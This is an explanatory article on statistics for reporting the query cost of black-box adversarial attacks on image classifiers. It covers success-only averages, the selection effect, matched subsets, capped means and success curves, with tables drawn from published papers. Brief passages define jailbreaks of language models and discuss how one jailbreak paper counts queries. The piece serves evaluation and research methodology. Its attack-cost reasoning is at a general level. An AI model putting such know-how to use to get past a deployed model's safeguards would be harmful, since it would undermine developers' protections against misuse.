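# How to report the query cost of black-box attacks: averages, success-at-budget curves and failed runs

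## What a query-based attack experiment records

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, altered so little that a person still recognizes the picture, and the model is a classifier, which assigns the photograph one label from a fixed list. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which alteration works best. A black-box attacker works without the parameters, sending inputs to the model and using its answers to choose the next input, as any customer of an online image-recognition service could. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they rely only on interfaces that exist for normal use.

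One input that the attacker sends and the model answers is a query. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, use the same definition and treat a low query count as the mark of a good attack. The reasons are partly commercial. Services charge for queries and limit their rate, and an attacker who sends thousands of near-identical pictures may raise suspicion. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reckoned that some rival methods could cost up to $150 per picture against Google's image service, which then charged $1.50 per 1,000 images. That is the price of 100,000 queries. (Some black-box attackers instead build a substitute model of their own and send the target only the finished picture. A query count is no measure of what that costs, so such attacks play no part here.)

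A query count means little until one knows what the attacker gets back for each query. In a score-based attack the model returns its confidence in the possible labels, so the attacker can tell whether a small change helped even when the label stayed the same. In a decision-based attack the model returns only the final label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, add an intermediate level at which the service returns scores for a few top labels, and they note that many real services work this way. The difference in cost is large. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts it at dozens of queries for strong score-based attacks against thousands for decision-based ones. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, three decision-based attacks averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries, while the authors' own score-based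 attack, SimBA, averaged 1,665. (Two of the three decision-based figures came from other papers.)

A score-based attack starts from the original picture and changes it to get a wrong label. A decision-based attack typically starts from a picture that already has a wrong label but looks nothing like the original, then reduces the difference between the two. It succeeds when the difference is small enough, so someone has to set a threshold.

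That threshold is the perturbation limit, written ε, which is the largest change an adversarial example may make to the original picture. Researchers usually measure the change as the largest shift in any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or as the straight-line distance between the two pictures (the ℓ2 norm). Success depends heavily on ε. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) varied ε for Square Attack, a score-based method that adds random colored squares to the picture and keeps the ones that help. Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images with ε at one step of the 256-level brightness scale, and on all of them at 32 steps.

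The attacker's goal also affects the number of queries. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, but a targeted attack must produce a particular one. For SimBA, the median was 944 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,038 for targeted ones. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) argues that readers can compare success rates from different papers only where these conditions match, and in many published comparisons they do not.

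The equivalent attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has tried to make it refuse, such as instructions for a crime. NIST describes the wider class as attacks that try to circumvent the protections developers add against misuse. The attacker sends a prompt, reads the reply, revises the prompt and tries again. Papers in this area often call each query a target call. Unlike image attacks, jailbreaks usually have no ε, because the prompt need not resemble any original. A changed label is enough to show that an attack on a classifier succeeded, but a person or another model has to decide whether a language model's reply is really harmful. The model can also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, which makes repeated attempts hard to count.

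### One run and its record

A run is one execution of an attack on one input or, for a jailbreak, on one harmful request. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, set out the score-based version in a form that fits most of the literature. Take a picture that the classifier labels correctly as y, and let f_t(x) be the score the model gives to label t on input x. The attacker tracks the margin

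L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_t(x), with the maximum over all labels t other than y.

The margin L is positive while the correct label scores highest, and the attack succeeds once L turns negative, which means another label scores higher. At each step, the attack proposes a changed picture within ε of the original, queries the model, and keeps the change only if L fell. The run stops when L turns negative or when the number of queries reaches the query limit, B.

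Each run produces a query count q and a success flag s. If s = 1, q is the number of queries the attack took. If s = 0, q equals the query budget B, and we know only that the attack needed more than B queries, if it could have succeeded at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends.

From N such records one can compute the success rate at any budget b up to the limit:

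S(b) = (number of inputs with s = 1 and q ≤ b) / N.

S(b) is the fraction of all attacked inputs, including the failures, on which the attack succeeds within b queries. It never falls as b grows, and it is unknown beyond the query limit B. The plot of S(b) against b is the success curve. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against three undefended classifiers with a limit of 2,500 queries, which gives one point on each classifier's curve. The classifiers' remaining accuracy was 1.6%, 3.1% and 15.1%. Every picture was correctly classified before the attack, so the success rates at 2,500 queries were 98.4%, 96.9% and 84.9%.

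Attack programs often run in iterations, and an iteration may take more than one query, so the query count q can exceed the number of iterations. SimBA first tries adding a small pattern to the picture. If the correct label's score does not fall, it tries subtracting the same pattern, which takes a second query. Guo and colleagues capped their untargeted runs at 10,000 iterations, which could mean up to 20,000 queries, and their targeted runs at 30,000 iterations, or up to 60,000 queries.

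### Why the counts are so uneven

Query counts for the same attack on the same model can vary widely from one image to the next. Guo and colleagues plotted them for 1,000 images and found most clustered at the low end, with a long tail to the right. For SimBA-DCT, a variant that changes only broad, low-frequency patterns in the image, the mean was 1,283 queries and the median 582. At least one image took only 36. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the attack of that name, reports a median of one query on the classifier VGG-16-BN. The vertical stripes with which the attack begins were enough for it to succeed on at least half the images.

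Zheng and colleagues examined the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's label changes, to explain why some images take more queries to attack than others. Every attack they tried failed on some images, and others took a great many queries. They then plotted the boundaries around selected easy and hard images. The easy images were close to a boundary, often among fragments of several classes, while the hard ones were far from any. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plots are flat slices through a space with many thousands of dimensions, and they show hand-picked images rather than measuring distance across the data set. The pattern is still what one would expect of an attack that moves in small steps.

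Each SimBA step moves the picture by a fixed length, 0.2 in the ImageNet experiments, in a direction perpendicular to all earlier steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, T steps move it at most 0.2 × √T from where it started. A boundary at distance 2 therefore takes at least 100 steps to reach, one at distance 4 at least 400, and one at distance 8 at least 1,600. Because doubling the distance quadruples the minimum, even a modest spread of distances produces a wide spread of query counts. Other attacks follow different rules, so this exact square relationship does not apply to them.

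Besides distance, the choice of attack affects how hard an image is. In the targeted runs, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for plain SimBA. But after 60,000 queries it had still failed on about 2.5% of the images, while plain SimBA succeeded on all of them. The target model matters too. Guo and colleagues found that some images took more than 10,000 queries on the Inception v3 classifier, which was noticeably harder to attack than the other two they tried.

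The skew is also not always strong. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, SimBA's mean was 322 queries and its median 297, so it hardly matters which one is reported. Whether a single average misleads should be checked in each experiment, which requires the individual query counts or at least two different summaries of them. Suya and colleagues complain that evaluations typically rely on success rates and query costs alone and ignore how success varies across examples.

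### What a paper must decide before it can print one number

A data set of a thousand runs contains a query count and a success flag for each run. To turn these into a number in a table, the experimenter has to make several choices, which differ between papers.

The first is which inputs to include. If the model already mislabels a picture, an untargeted attack counts as successful without changing it. To avoid inflating the success rate, Guo and colleagues used only pictures that the model had classified correctly, as did Fu and colleagues. Even a single paper can treat awkward cases differently. In their plot of hard images, Zheng and colleagues entered a count of zero where a score-based attack could not start properly, but left out images on which a decision-based attack could not start.

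The experiment also records its query limit. Fu and colleagues stopped at 2,500. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) gives results at 7,000, many other papers use 10,000, and Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 in a targeted experiment where the attacker got only the top label's score. A larger limit can raise the success rate by giving slow attacks time to succeed. These late successes use many queries, so they can also raise the average number of queries per success.

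The experimenter must also decide how to count failed runs. One option is to leave them out of the average. Zheng and colleagues do this, reporting the mean and median for successful attacks only and accounting for failures in a separate success rate. Another option is to include each failure at the query limit. For the same experiments, *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) averages only successful runs in the main paper and includes failures as 10,000 queries each in the supplement.

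The last choice is whether to summarize the query counts as a mean, a median or a curve. Guo and colleagues preferred the median, which they considered more representative of a skewed distribution, though their main table lists means. The choice can change how close two attacks appear. In the *Square Attack* comparison, one rival method was competitive by median but between 2 and 7 times worse by mean, and it also failed more often. Some papers avoid the choice by reporting nearly everything. *ADBA* (2024), on a decision-based attack, reports means (below 800 queries), medians (below 400), success rates and a plot of success against queries, which shows that about 90% of attacks had succeeded by 1,000 queries.

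Researchers comparing attacks must also decide whether to rerun the rival attacks or copy their published figures. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a new score-based attack, reports the two kinds of comparison in separate tables. One table sets the new results beside figures from earlier literature and warns that these are not fully matched reruns. Another gives comparisons the authors ran themselves, on the same images and with the same way of counting queries. Without the second table, an apparent difference in query cost might only reflect different ways of counting.

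### Ten inputs and two attacks

A small invented data set shows the effect of each of these decisions. Attacks A and B each run once on the same ten inputs against the same model, with a limit of 10,000 queries per run. The entries are the number of queries to success.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 110 | 200 |
| 5 | failed | 400 |
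| 6 | failed | 800 |
| 7 | failed | 1,500 |
| 8 | failed | 3,000 |
| 9 | failed | 6,000 |
| 10 | failed | failed |

Every failed run used its full 10,000 queries. The numbers are tidier than real ones, but the pattern is realistic enough, with many successes that took few queries, a few that took many, and one input on which both attacks fail. Ten inputs would be far too few for a real comparison. Zheng and colleagues found that results for sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures changed little when they drew a fresh set, while results for single pictures varied widely.

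At the full budget, Attack A succeeds on 40% of the inputs and Attack B on 90%. Attack B breaks every input that Attack A breaks and five more, but Attack A uses fewer queries on the inputs they both break.

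## Averaging queries over successful runs only

Most papers would summarize these ten inputs with two numbers per attack: the success rate, and the mean or median number of queries over the successful runs. The success-only mean is

m = (sum of q over all runs with s = 1) / (number of runs with s = 1),

where q is a run's query count and s its success flag. The success-only median is the middle value of the same counts. Failed runs lower the success rate and have no effect on either average.

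Attack A succeeds on 40% of inputs, and its successful runs take a mean of 50 queries and a median of 35. Attack B succeeds on 90%, with a mean of 1,342 queries and a median of 400. Attack B's mean is about 27 times Attack A's, but on the four inputs that both attacks break, Attack B averages 95 queries, less than twice as many as Attack A.

### How the convention became standard

The practice of averaging queries over successful runs began in experiments where almost every run succeeded. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used a score-based attack now known as NES, after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows from. NES queries the model with many randomly altered copies of a picture and uses the scores to estimate which change would help most. They ran it as a targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with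 a cap of one million queries per run. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries, and they also plotted the distribution of query counts. Including the eight failures in the median would barely change it.

Failures became common once researchers lowered the query limit. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, stopped every run at 10,000 queries and stated that their averages covered successful attacks only. Their attacks were untargeted, which is easier than targeted, yet NES failed on 22.2% of images under an ℓ∞ constraint and 34.4% under an ℓ2 constraint. *Square Attack* uses the same query limit, which it describes as standard in the literature, and reports the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

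Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and *ADBA*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, still average over successful runs only. *ADBA* does not state this rule beside its table, but one attack there fails on 87% of images at a limit of 10,000 queries and still has a mean of 1,220, which is possible only if the failures are left out.

### Reasons to leave the failures out

The success-only average measures what a working attack costs, which is what an attacker who needs one adversarial example wants to know. Ilyas and colleagues quoted $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial service that detects indecent images. At that rate, their median run would cost about $28.

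A failed run is censored, so the number of queries it would have needed is unknown. Any number substituted for it would depend on the query limit the experimenter chose, making the average depend partly on that choice. The success-only average uses only observed query counts.

The median has a further advantage with counts as uneven as these, because a few very long runs barely move it. *Square Attack* tests seven variants of its method on 1,000 pictures, and no variant failed on any of them, so all seven averages cover the same pictures. Two of the variants differed only in whether they started from vertical stripes or random noise. Their means were almost equal, at 401 queries for stripes and 393 for noise, but their medians were 48 and 132. Starting from stripes greatly reduced the number of queries needed for a typical picture but did not reduce the total, which the long runs dominated.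 The mean matters to an attacker who plans to alter thousands of pictures, while the median matters more to one who needs a single picture and can choose an easy one. A paper should report both, since neither can be worked out from the other.

These are good reasons, and where every run succeeds there is nothing to set against them.

### The selection effect

When some runs fail, each attack's average covers a different set of inputs. A weak attack fails on the hard inputs, so its average excludes them. A stronger attack succeeds on some of them, usually after many queries, which raises its average. This selection effect can make an attack look less query-efficient because it succeeded more often.

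In the ten-input example, Attack B uses 380 queries on the four inputs that Attack A also breaks and 11,700 on the five that only B breaks. Those five successes account for 97% of the queries in B's average.

The same effect appears within a single attack when the query limit changes. With a limit of 1,000 queries per run, Attack B's success rate would have been 60%, its mean 263 and its median 140. With a limit of 250, the figures would have been 40%, 95 and 70. The attack makes the same queries in the same order in each case, so a researcher can cut an attack's reported query count by more than nine-tenths just by lowering the limit.

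The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the stronger attack breaks everything the weaker one does. Let S₁ be the success rate of the weaker attack and S₂ that of the stronger. The stronger attack's success-only mean is then

m₂ = (S₁ × m_shared + (S₂ − S₁) × m_extra) / S₂,

where m_shared is its mean on the inputs that both attacks break and m_extra its mean on the inputs that only it breaks.

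An early example comes from *Prior Convictions*, which introduced an attack called Bandits. It estimates a useful change much as NES does but reuses information from earlier steps, since the best direction changes little between steps. (The full version also assumes that neighboring pixels need similar changes.) Under the ℓ∞ limit, the simpler version of Bandits failed on 11.6% of pictures, about half as many as NES, but its success-only mean was slightly higher, at 1,781 queries against 1,735. On the pictures that NES had also broken, it averaged only 1,214 queries, 30% fewer than NES. If it broke all of those, the formula puts its mean on the pictures that only Bandits broke at about 5,900 queries. These made up an eighth of its successes, and including them made Bandits look slightly less efficient than NES.

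Using the median does not fix this problem. By the success-only median number of queries, an attack has reached half of its final success rate. An attack that eventually breaks 98% of inputs has broken 49% of them by that point, while one that eventually breaks 26% has broken only 13%. Comparing the two medians therefore means comparing the number of queries needed to break about half the inputs with the number needed to break the easiest 13%.

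*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* shows how large this effect can be. The paper introduces SWITCH, a score-based attack guided by a second model that the attacker owns. At each step, SWITCH calculates the change that would work best on the attacker's model and tries it on the target. If the change does not help, SWITCH considers the opposite change, which takes a second query. When both directions fail, a variant called SWITCH-RGF uses about 50 queries to estimate a better one from the target's scores. For comparison, the experiments also include a stripped-down version, NO SWITCH, which follows the attacker's model at every step whether or not this helps.

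They tested these three versions and up to seven earlier attacks on three datasets of small images, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each and a limit of 10,000 queries. The next table gives the results of untargeted ℓ2 attacks on DenseNet-121, an undefended TinyImageNet classifier. Both averages cover successful runs only.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
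| RGF | 99.4% | 1,485 | 1,173 |
| P-RGF | 99.5% | 1,218 | 792 |
| Bandits | 98.7% | 1,032 | 576 |
| PPBA | 99.7% | 1,151 | 851 |
| SignHunter | 97.6% | 560 | 188 |
| Square Attack | 98.5% | 566 | 187 |
| NO SWITCH | 25.6% | 399 | 35 |
| SWITCH | 98.6% | 174 | 54 |
| SWITCH-RGF | 99.4% | 1,010 | 640 |

NO SWITCH fails on three pictures out of four and has the lowest median of the nine attacks, less than a fifth of Square Attack's. Its mean is the second lowest. But by 187 queries Square Attack had already broken 49% of all the pictures, nearly twice as many as NO SWITCH managed with its full 10,000. (With failures included, as in the paper's supplement, its median is 10,000.)

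Targeted attacks produced a more extreme result. Against ResNeXt-101, another undefended classifier, NO SWITCH succeeded on only 35 pictures (3.5%). Over those pictures, it had a mean of 201 queries and a median of 62, by far the lowest in the comparison. SWITCH had the next lowest figures, a mean of 1,453 and a median of 538, calculated over the 684 pictures (68.4%) on which it succeeded.

The paper calls NO SWITCH's success rate unsatisfactory, so it does not mislead readers about which attack is better. But it also credits NO SWITCH with high query efficiency, which it attributes to using only one query per step. That probably explains part of the difference in average queries. However, SWITCH never uses more than two queries per step, and NO SWITCH presumably succeeds only on pictures where the attacker's own model is a good guide from the start. SWITCH would need few queries on those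 pictures too. The published averages do not show how SWITCH did on the pictures that NO SWITCH broke, so readers cannot separate the effect of fewer queries per step from the effect of easier pictures.

Success rates can also differ widely between published attacks, not just when one attack is deliberately weakened, as NO SWITCH is. *ADBA* compares its own method with four published decision-based attacks on ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, the HSJA attack has a mean of 1,220 queries and a median of 401, while the RayS attack has a mean of 1,243.5 and a median of 721. HSJA appears to need fewer queries by both measures, but it succeeded on 12.7% of images, compared with 98.8% for RayS.

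### Averaging over the same inputs

An obvious fix is to average every attack over the same inputs. The experimenter picks a reference attack, usually the weakest in the comparison, and calculates each attack's matched-subset mean, which is its average over only those inputs that the reference attack also breaks. *Prior Convictions* already had a column of this kind, with NES as the reference, "for purposes of direct comparison." Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, adopted the column and called it a fairer measure, because a more successful attack can look worse in the ordinary average if it breaks difficult images just before the query limit.

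Their own attack, Parsimonious, moves each pixel up or down by the full amount ε allows and searches for the best pattern of ups and downs, starting with large blocks of pixels. They compared it with NES and Bandits in several settings. One target was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to attack, with a limit of 20,000 queries. Another was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with a limit of 10,000 queries and a small ε of 0.01 (pixel values run from 0 to 1).

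| Target | Attack | Success rate | Success-only mean | Mean on images NES also breaks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| | Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| | Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | NES | 48.2% | 3,598 | 3,598 |
| | Bandits | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,052 |
| | Parsimonious | 81.3% | 2,141 | 852 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging over only the matched images lowers the mean for Bandits from 1,877 queries to 520, and the mean for Parsimonious from 1,261 to 247. If Bandits broke every image that NES did, about a quarter of its successes used four-fifths of its queries. Parsimonious needs 33% fewer queries than Bandits in the ordinary average and 53% fewer on the matched images. On ImageNet, the gap grows from about 8% to 19%. A reader who saw only the ordinary ImageNet averages would conclude that the two attacks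 need nearly the same number of queries and that Parsimonious only succeeds somewhat more often.

In those two settings the correction widened an existing lead, but in *Square Attack* it reversed the order. Under the ℓ2 limit on the Inception v3 classifier, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries over its successful runs and had a failure rate of 35.5%, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 and had a failure rate of 7.1%. *Square Attack* attributes its method's high average to the "hard" cases on which its competitors failed, so it recalculates the figures over the images that all three attacks broke. SimBA-DCT's mean hardly moved, to 647, and Square Attack's fell to 352. The order also reversed on ResNet-50, where SimBA-DCT's mean went from 582 to 563 and Square Attack's from 616 to 287. The failure rates there were 12.7% and 0.7%, so a gap of 12 percentage points was enough to put the wrong attack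 first. The uncorrected medians ranked the two attacks correctly on both classifiers, although the SWITCH results show that medians are not always reliable in this way.

One serious limitation of the matched-subset mean is that its value depends on the reference attack. In the ten-input example, Attack B's matched-subset mean is 95 queries with Attack A as the reference, but it would be 440 if the reference were an attack that breaks the first seven inputs. Attack B is the same in both cases, so neither number measures how many queries it needs in general.

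This makes figures from different papers hard to compare, even when they use the same reference attack. *Prior Convictions* reports a mean of 703 queries for Bandits on the ImageNet images that NES breaks. Moon and colleagues reran the experiment with the same classifier, ε and query limit, and got 603. NES broke 77.8% of the images in the original experiment and 80.3% in the rerun. The rerun also used newer settings for Bandits, obtained from its inventors, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the change in the subset. *Square Attack* instead averages over only the images that every attack in the comparison breaks, so adding a weak attack to the table changes every attack's average.

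The matched-subset mean also excludes hard inputs. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it covers at most 29.5% of the images and leaves out at least another 18.5% that Parsimonious broke and NES did not. The new attack had its greatest advantage on these images. By the same arithmetic as before, Bandits averaged about 6,300 queries on its extra successes and Parsimonious about 2,900 on its own extra successes. Those runs matter more than the easy ones for judging how well the model resists attack.

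A different problem arises when the reference attack is strong, because restricting the average to the pictures it breaks excludes almost none. In a targeted experiment with a limit of 100,000 queries, Moon and colleagues again used NES as the reference, but this time NES broke 99.7% of the pictures and Bandits only 92.3%. The restriction left the mean for Bandits at exactly 26,421 queries, while the mean for NES, 16,284, still included at least 70 pictures on which Bandits had failed. The two means therefore covered different pictures, although their column was meant for matched comparison. The mismatch did no harm here, because Bandits needed more queries on average even without its failures. To guarantee a common set, one has to keep only the inputs that both attacks break, as *Square Attack* does.

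### Whether the success rate beside it is enough

Defenders of averaging over successful runs only can reply that the practice misleads nobody, because the success rate is in the next column. Readers can see that NO SWITCH succeeds on a quarter of the images and give less weight to its median query count.

Papers do not always report the success rate alongside the average, however. *Square Attack* opens with a chart of only the mean queries of successful attacks. The chart is reasonably fair, since no ℓ∞ attack in the paper's ImageNet comparison failed on more than 3.4% of images. In their survey's section on evaluating attacks, Bhambri and colleagues list the number of queries and the size of the perturbation but not the success rate. By those criteria, and using medians, NO SWITCH would be the best attack on DenseNet-121.

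Whether the success rate and the mean query count are enough to rank two attacks depends on their values. The easiest case is when one attack has both the higher success rate and the lower mean. Leaving out failed runs normally lowers the weaker attack's mean more, because it fails on more of the hard inputs, so if its mean is still higher, the ranking is reliable. For example, in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on WRN-40, a CIFAR-10 classifier, SWITCH succeeded on 98% of images with a mean of 68 queries, while NO SWITCH succeeded on 91.8% with a mean of 120.

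Two numbers are also enough when both success rates are close to 100%, and one can calculate how close they have to be. Call the attack with the lower mean X and the other Y, with success rates S_X and S_Y and a query limit of B. The inputs that X missed are a share 1 − S_X of the whole set, and Y spent at most B queries on each one that it broke. Those inputs can therefore have raised Y's mean by at most

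(1 − S_X) × B / S_Y.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, each percentage point that X falls short of full success can account for about 100 queries of the gap between the two means. If the gap is clearly larger than X's total shortfall can account for, selection cannot explain it. Removing the inputs that only X broke can shift X's mean too, but only slightly when Y's success rate is also near 100%.

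In the DenseNet-121 table, SWITCH has a success rate of 98.6% and a mean of 174 queries, and Square Attack has 98.5% and 566. By the formula, selection can explain at most 142 of the 392-query difference, so SWITCH does use fewer queries on the pictures that both attacks break. *ADBA*'s comparison with RayS passes the same test. On ResNet-50, ADBA needs 450 fewer queries than RayS on average, and selection could account for about 90 of them. On the VGG-19 classifier, both attacks broke every picture, so selection cannot affect the comparison.

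SignHunter and Square Attack fail the test even though their success rates, 97.6% and 98.5%, are nearly equal. Their means differ by six queries, and selection could account for a difference of more than 240, so the table does not show which attack uses fewer queries on the images that both break. The problem is worse when two attacks have equal success rates well below 100%, because attacks that each break half the inputs may have broken different halves.

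That leaves the common case in which one attack has both the higher success rate and the higher average, by a margin that the formula cannot rule out. Here the published numbers are compatible with opposite conclusions. Suppose a third attack, C, takes 10 queries on each of the first four inputs in the ten-input example, then 400, 800, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,340 on the next five, and fails on the last. Its success rate of 90%, mean of 1,342 and median of 400 are the same as Attack B's, so a table of these three figures would have identical rows for B and C. Yet on the inputs that Attack A breaks, Attack C needs a fifth as many queries as Attack A, and Attack B needs nearly twice as many.

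HSJA and RayS are in this position on ResNet-50. If RayS succeeded on every image that HSJA did, its published mean, median and success rate would be consistent with an average of either one query or more than 7,000 on those images.

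## Giving failed runs a cost or treating them as unfinished

HSJA and RayS have similar average query counts in the *ADBA* comparison because the averages leave out failed runs, and 87% of HSJA's runs failed after using 10,000 queries each. The capped mean is the mean number of queries over all runs, with each failed run counted as B queries. With B = 10,000, it is about 8,885 queries per image for HSJA and about 1,349 for RayS.

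For an attack with success rate s and success-only mean m,

capped mean = s × m + (1 − s) × B.

In the ten-input example, Attack A has a capped mean of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,020 queries, and Attack B has a capped mean of 0.9 × 1,342 + 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 2,208. Attack B's success-only mean was about 27 times Attack A's, but its capped mean is little more than a third of Attack A's.

Anyone can calculate the capped mean from a published success rate, success-only mean and query limit, so it adds no information to those three numbers. Attack B averages 95 queries and Attack C averages 10 on the four inputs that Attack A breaks, yet both have a capped mean of 2,208.

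### The case for charging the limit

Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, argued for also reporting an average that includes failed runs. Their attack, PPBA, changes broad, low-frequency patterns in a picture and favors the kinds of steps that have already lowered the correct label's score. They consider the mean over successful runs more useful, but warn that it "gives a false sense for low success rate attack methods," so they print the average over all images beside it. They also cut the query limit from the usual 10,000, which they thought unrealistically high, to 2,000.

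Their ℓ∞ experiments on 1,000 ImageNet pictures show why the second average matters.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Success-only mean | Capped mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 84.9% | 409 | 648 |
| | PPBA | 96.6% | 427 | 481 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 87.7% | 238 | 454 |
| | PPBA | 98.2% | 337 | 367 |

On ResNet-50, Bandits uses 18 fewer queries than PPBA over successful runs but 167 more over all runs. The order also reverses on VGG-16. The selection effect could account for a gap of up to 313 queries on ResNet-50, by the bound in the previous section, so the 18-query lead is not evidence that Bandits needs fewer queries than PPBA on the same pictures.

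The capped mean can also make a small apparent improvement disappear. Li and colleagues tested a version of NES that searches only a random subset of the directions. On ResNet-50, this lowered the success-only mean by 4%, from 1,078 queries to 1,035. But the success rate also fell, from 52.0% to 50.7%, and the capped mean fell by less than 1%, from 1,521 to 1,511. On VGG-16, the success-only mean fell by 14 queries while the capped mean rose by 8.

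The next table shows the success-only figures for the untargeted ℓ2 attacks on DenseNet-121 next to the capped figures from the supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

| Attack | Success rate | Success-only mean | Capped mean | Success-only median | Capped median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bandits | 98.7% | 1,032 | 1,148 | 576 | 585 |
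| SignHunter | 97.6% | 560 | 786 | 188 | 204 |
| Square Attack | 98.5% | 566 | 707 | 187 | 196 |
| NO SWITCH | 25.6% | 399 | 7,542 | 35 | 10,000 |
| SWITCH | 98.6% | 174 | 311 | 54 | 56 |
| SWITCH-RGF | 99.4% | 1,010 | 1,064 | 640 | 663 |

NO SWITCH goes from the second-lowest mean to the highest, and from the lowest median to the highest. SignHunter and Square Attack had almost equal success-only means, but Square Attack's mean is now 79 queries lower because SignHunter failed on nine more pictures.

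Papers on language models also use averages of this kind, but do not always describe them as such. *Graph of Attacks* (2025), a jailbreak paper, divides the total number of queries by the total number of goals, including those on which the attack failed. This gives a capped mean if every failed run uses its full allowance. But the paper describes the average as the number of queries needed for a successful jailbreak, so a reader relying on the description alone would take it for a success-only mean.

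### The area under the success curve

To avoid relying on averages alone, Li and colleagues also plotted the success curve and measured the area under it up to the query limit. A larger area is better because more inputs broke sooner. For a fixed query limit, this area gives the same information as the capped mean.

The success curve S(b) starts at zero and rises by 1/N each time the attack breaks another of the N inputs. An input that breaks after q queries therefore adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from q to B, with an area of (B − q)/N. A failed run adds nothing. There are s × N successes and their query counts average m, so the strips add up to

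area = s × (B − m) = B − [s × m + (1 − s) × B] = B − capped mean.

In the ℓ2 test on ResNet-50, PPBA succeeded on 84.8% of pictures, with a mean of 430 queries over the successes and a limit of 2,000. The formula gives a capped mean of 669, and the ℓ2 table lists 668. Subtracting 668 from 2,000 gives an area of 1,332, and the table lists 1,331.3. All 18 entries in the table agree with the identity to within 7 queries.

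Most entries in the ℓ∞ table agree equally well. But the areas for NES are 18 to 39 too large, and one of the areas for Bandits is 19 too small. These gaps are too big to come from rounding, so they probably come from a mistake or from how the authors drew those curves.

Li and colleagues added the area under the curve because a few very long runs can dominate a mean. But if the area is a fixed number minus the capped mean, long runs affect both equally and the two always rank attacks in the same order, so a table that includes one gains no information from the other. The curve itself does contain more information than its area, because curves of different shapes can have the same area.

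### Why the capped median jumps

The capped median is the middle query count over all runs, again with failures counted as B. In the ten-input example, it is 10,000 for Attack A and 600 for Attack B. It is comparable across attacks because it is the query count at which an attack has broken half of all inputs, whereas the success-only median is the count at which it has reached half of its own successes.

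The capped median also doesn't depend on the query limit, provided the limit is high enough for the attack to break more than half the inputs. Attack B's capped median would be 600 at any limit of 800 queries or more.

When more than half the runs fail, the middle run is a failure, so the capped median equals B however quickly the other runs succeeded. The capped median can therefore jump suddenly when the success rate drops below 50%. For targeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* reports that NO SWITCH had a capped median of 144 queries on the classifier where it succeeded 53.2% of the time, and 10,000 where it succeeded 43.1% of the time. The capped means were much closer, at 4,722 and 5,735.

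Near the jump, the capped median can also rank two attacks unreliably. In targeted attacks on one ResNeXt-101 classifier, Square Attack succeeded on 49.3% of images and PPBA on 50.3%. Their capped medians were 10,000 and 9,794, which puts PPBA slightly ahead. But PPBA's median comes from one of its slowest successes, and Square Attack had the lower capped mean, 6,691 against 7,111.

### How much of the number is the limit

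When an attack often fails, its capped mean depends mostly on B, which the experimenter chooses. Failures contribute 7,440 of the 7,542 queries in NO SWITCH's capped mean. If the experimenters had allowed 100,000 queries per run and NO SWITCH had broken no more pictures, its capped mean would have been 0.256 × 399 + 0.744 × 100,000, or about 74,500, even though the same runs would have succeeded after the same number of queries.

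Even for a strong attack, a few failed runs can make up much of the capped mean. SWITCH failed on only 14 of 1,000 pictures, but those 14 runs account for 140 of the 311 queries in its capped mean.

The limit determines how heavily the capped mean weighs success against speed. Each additional percentage point of failures adds (B − m)/100 queries to the capped mean, which is just under 100 queries when the limit is 10,000 and under 20 when it is 2,000. Raising the limit therefore favors attacks that eventually break more inputs over attacks that break inputs quickly.

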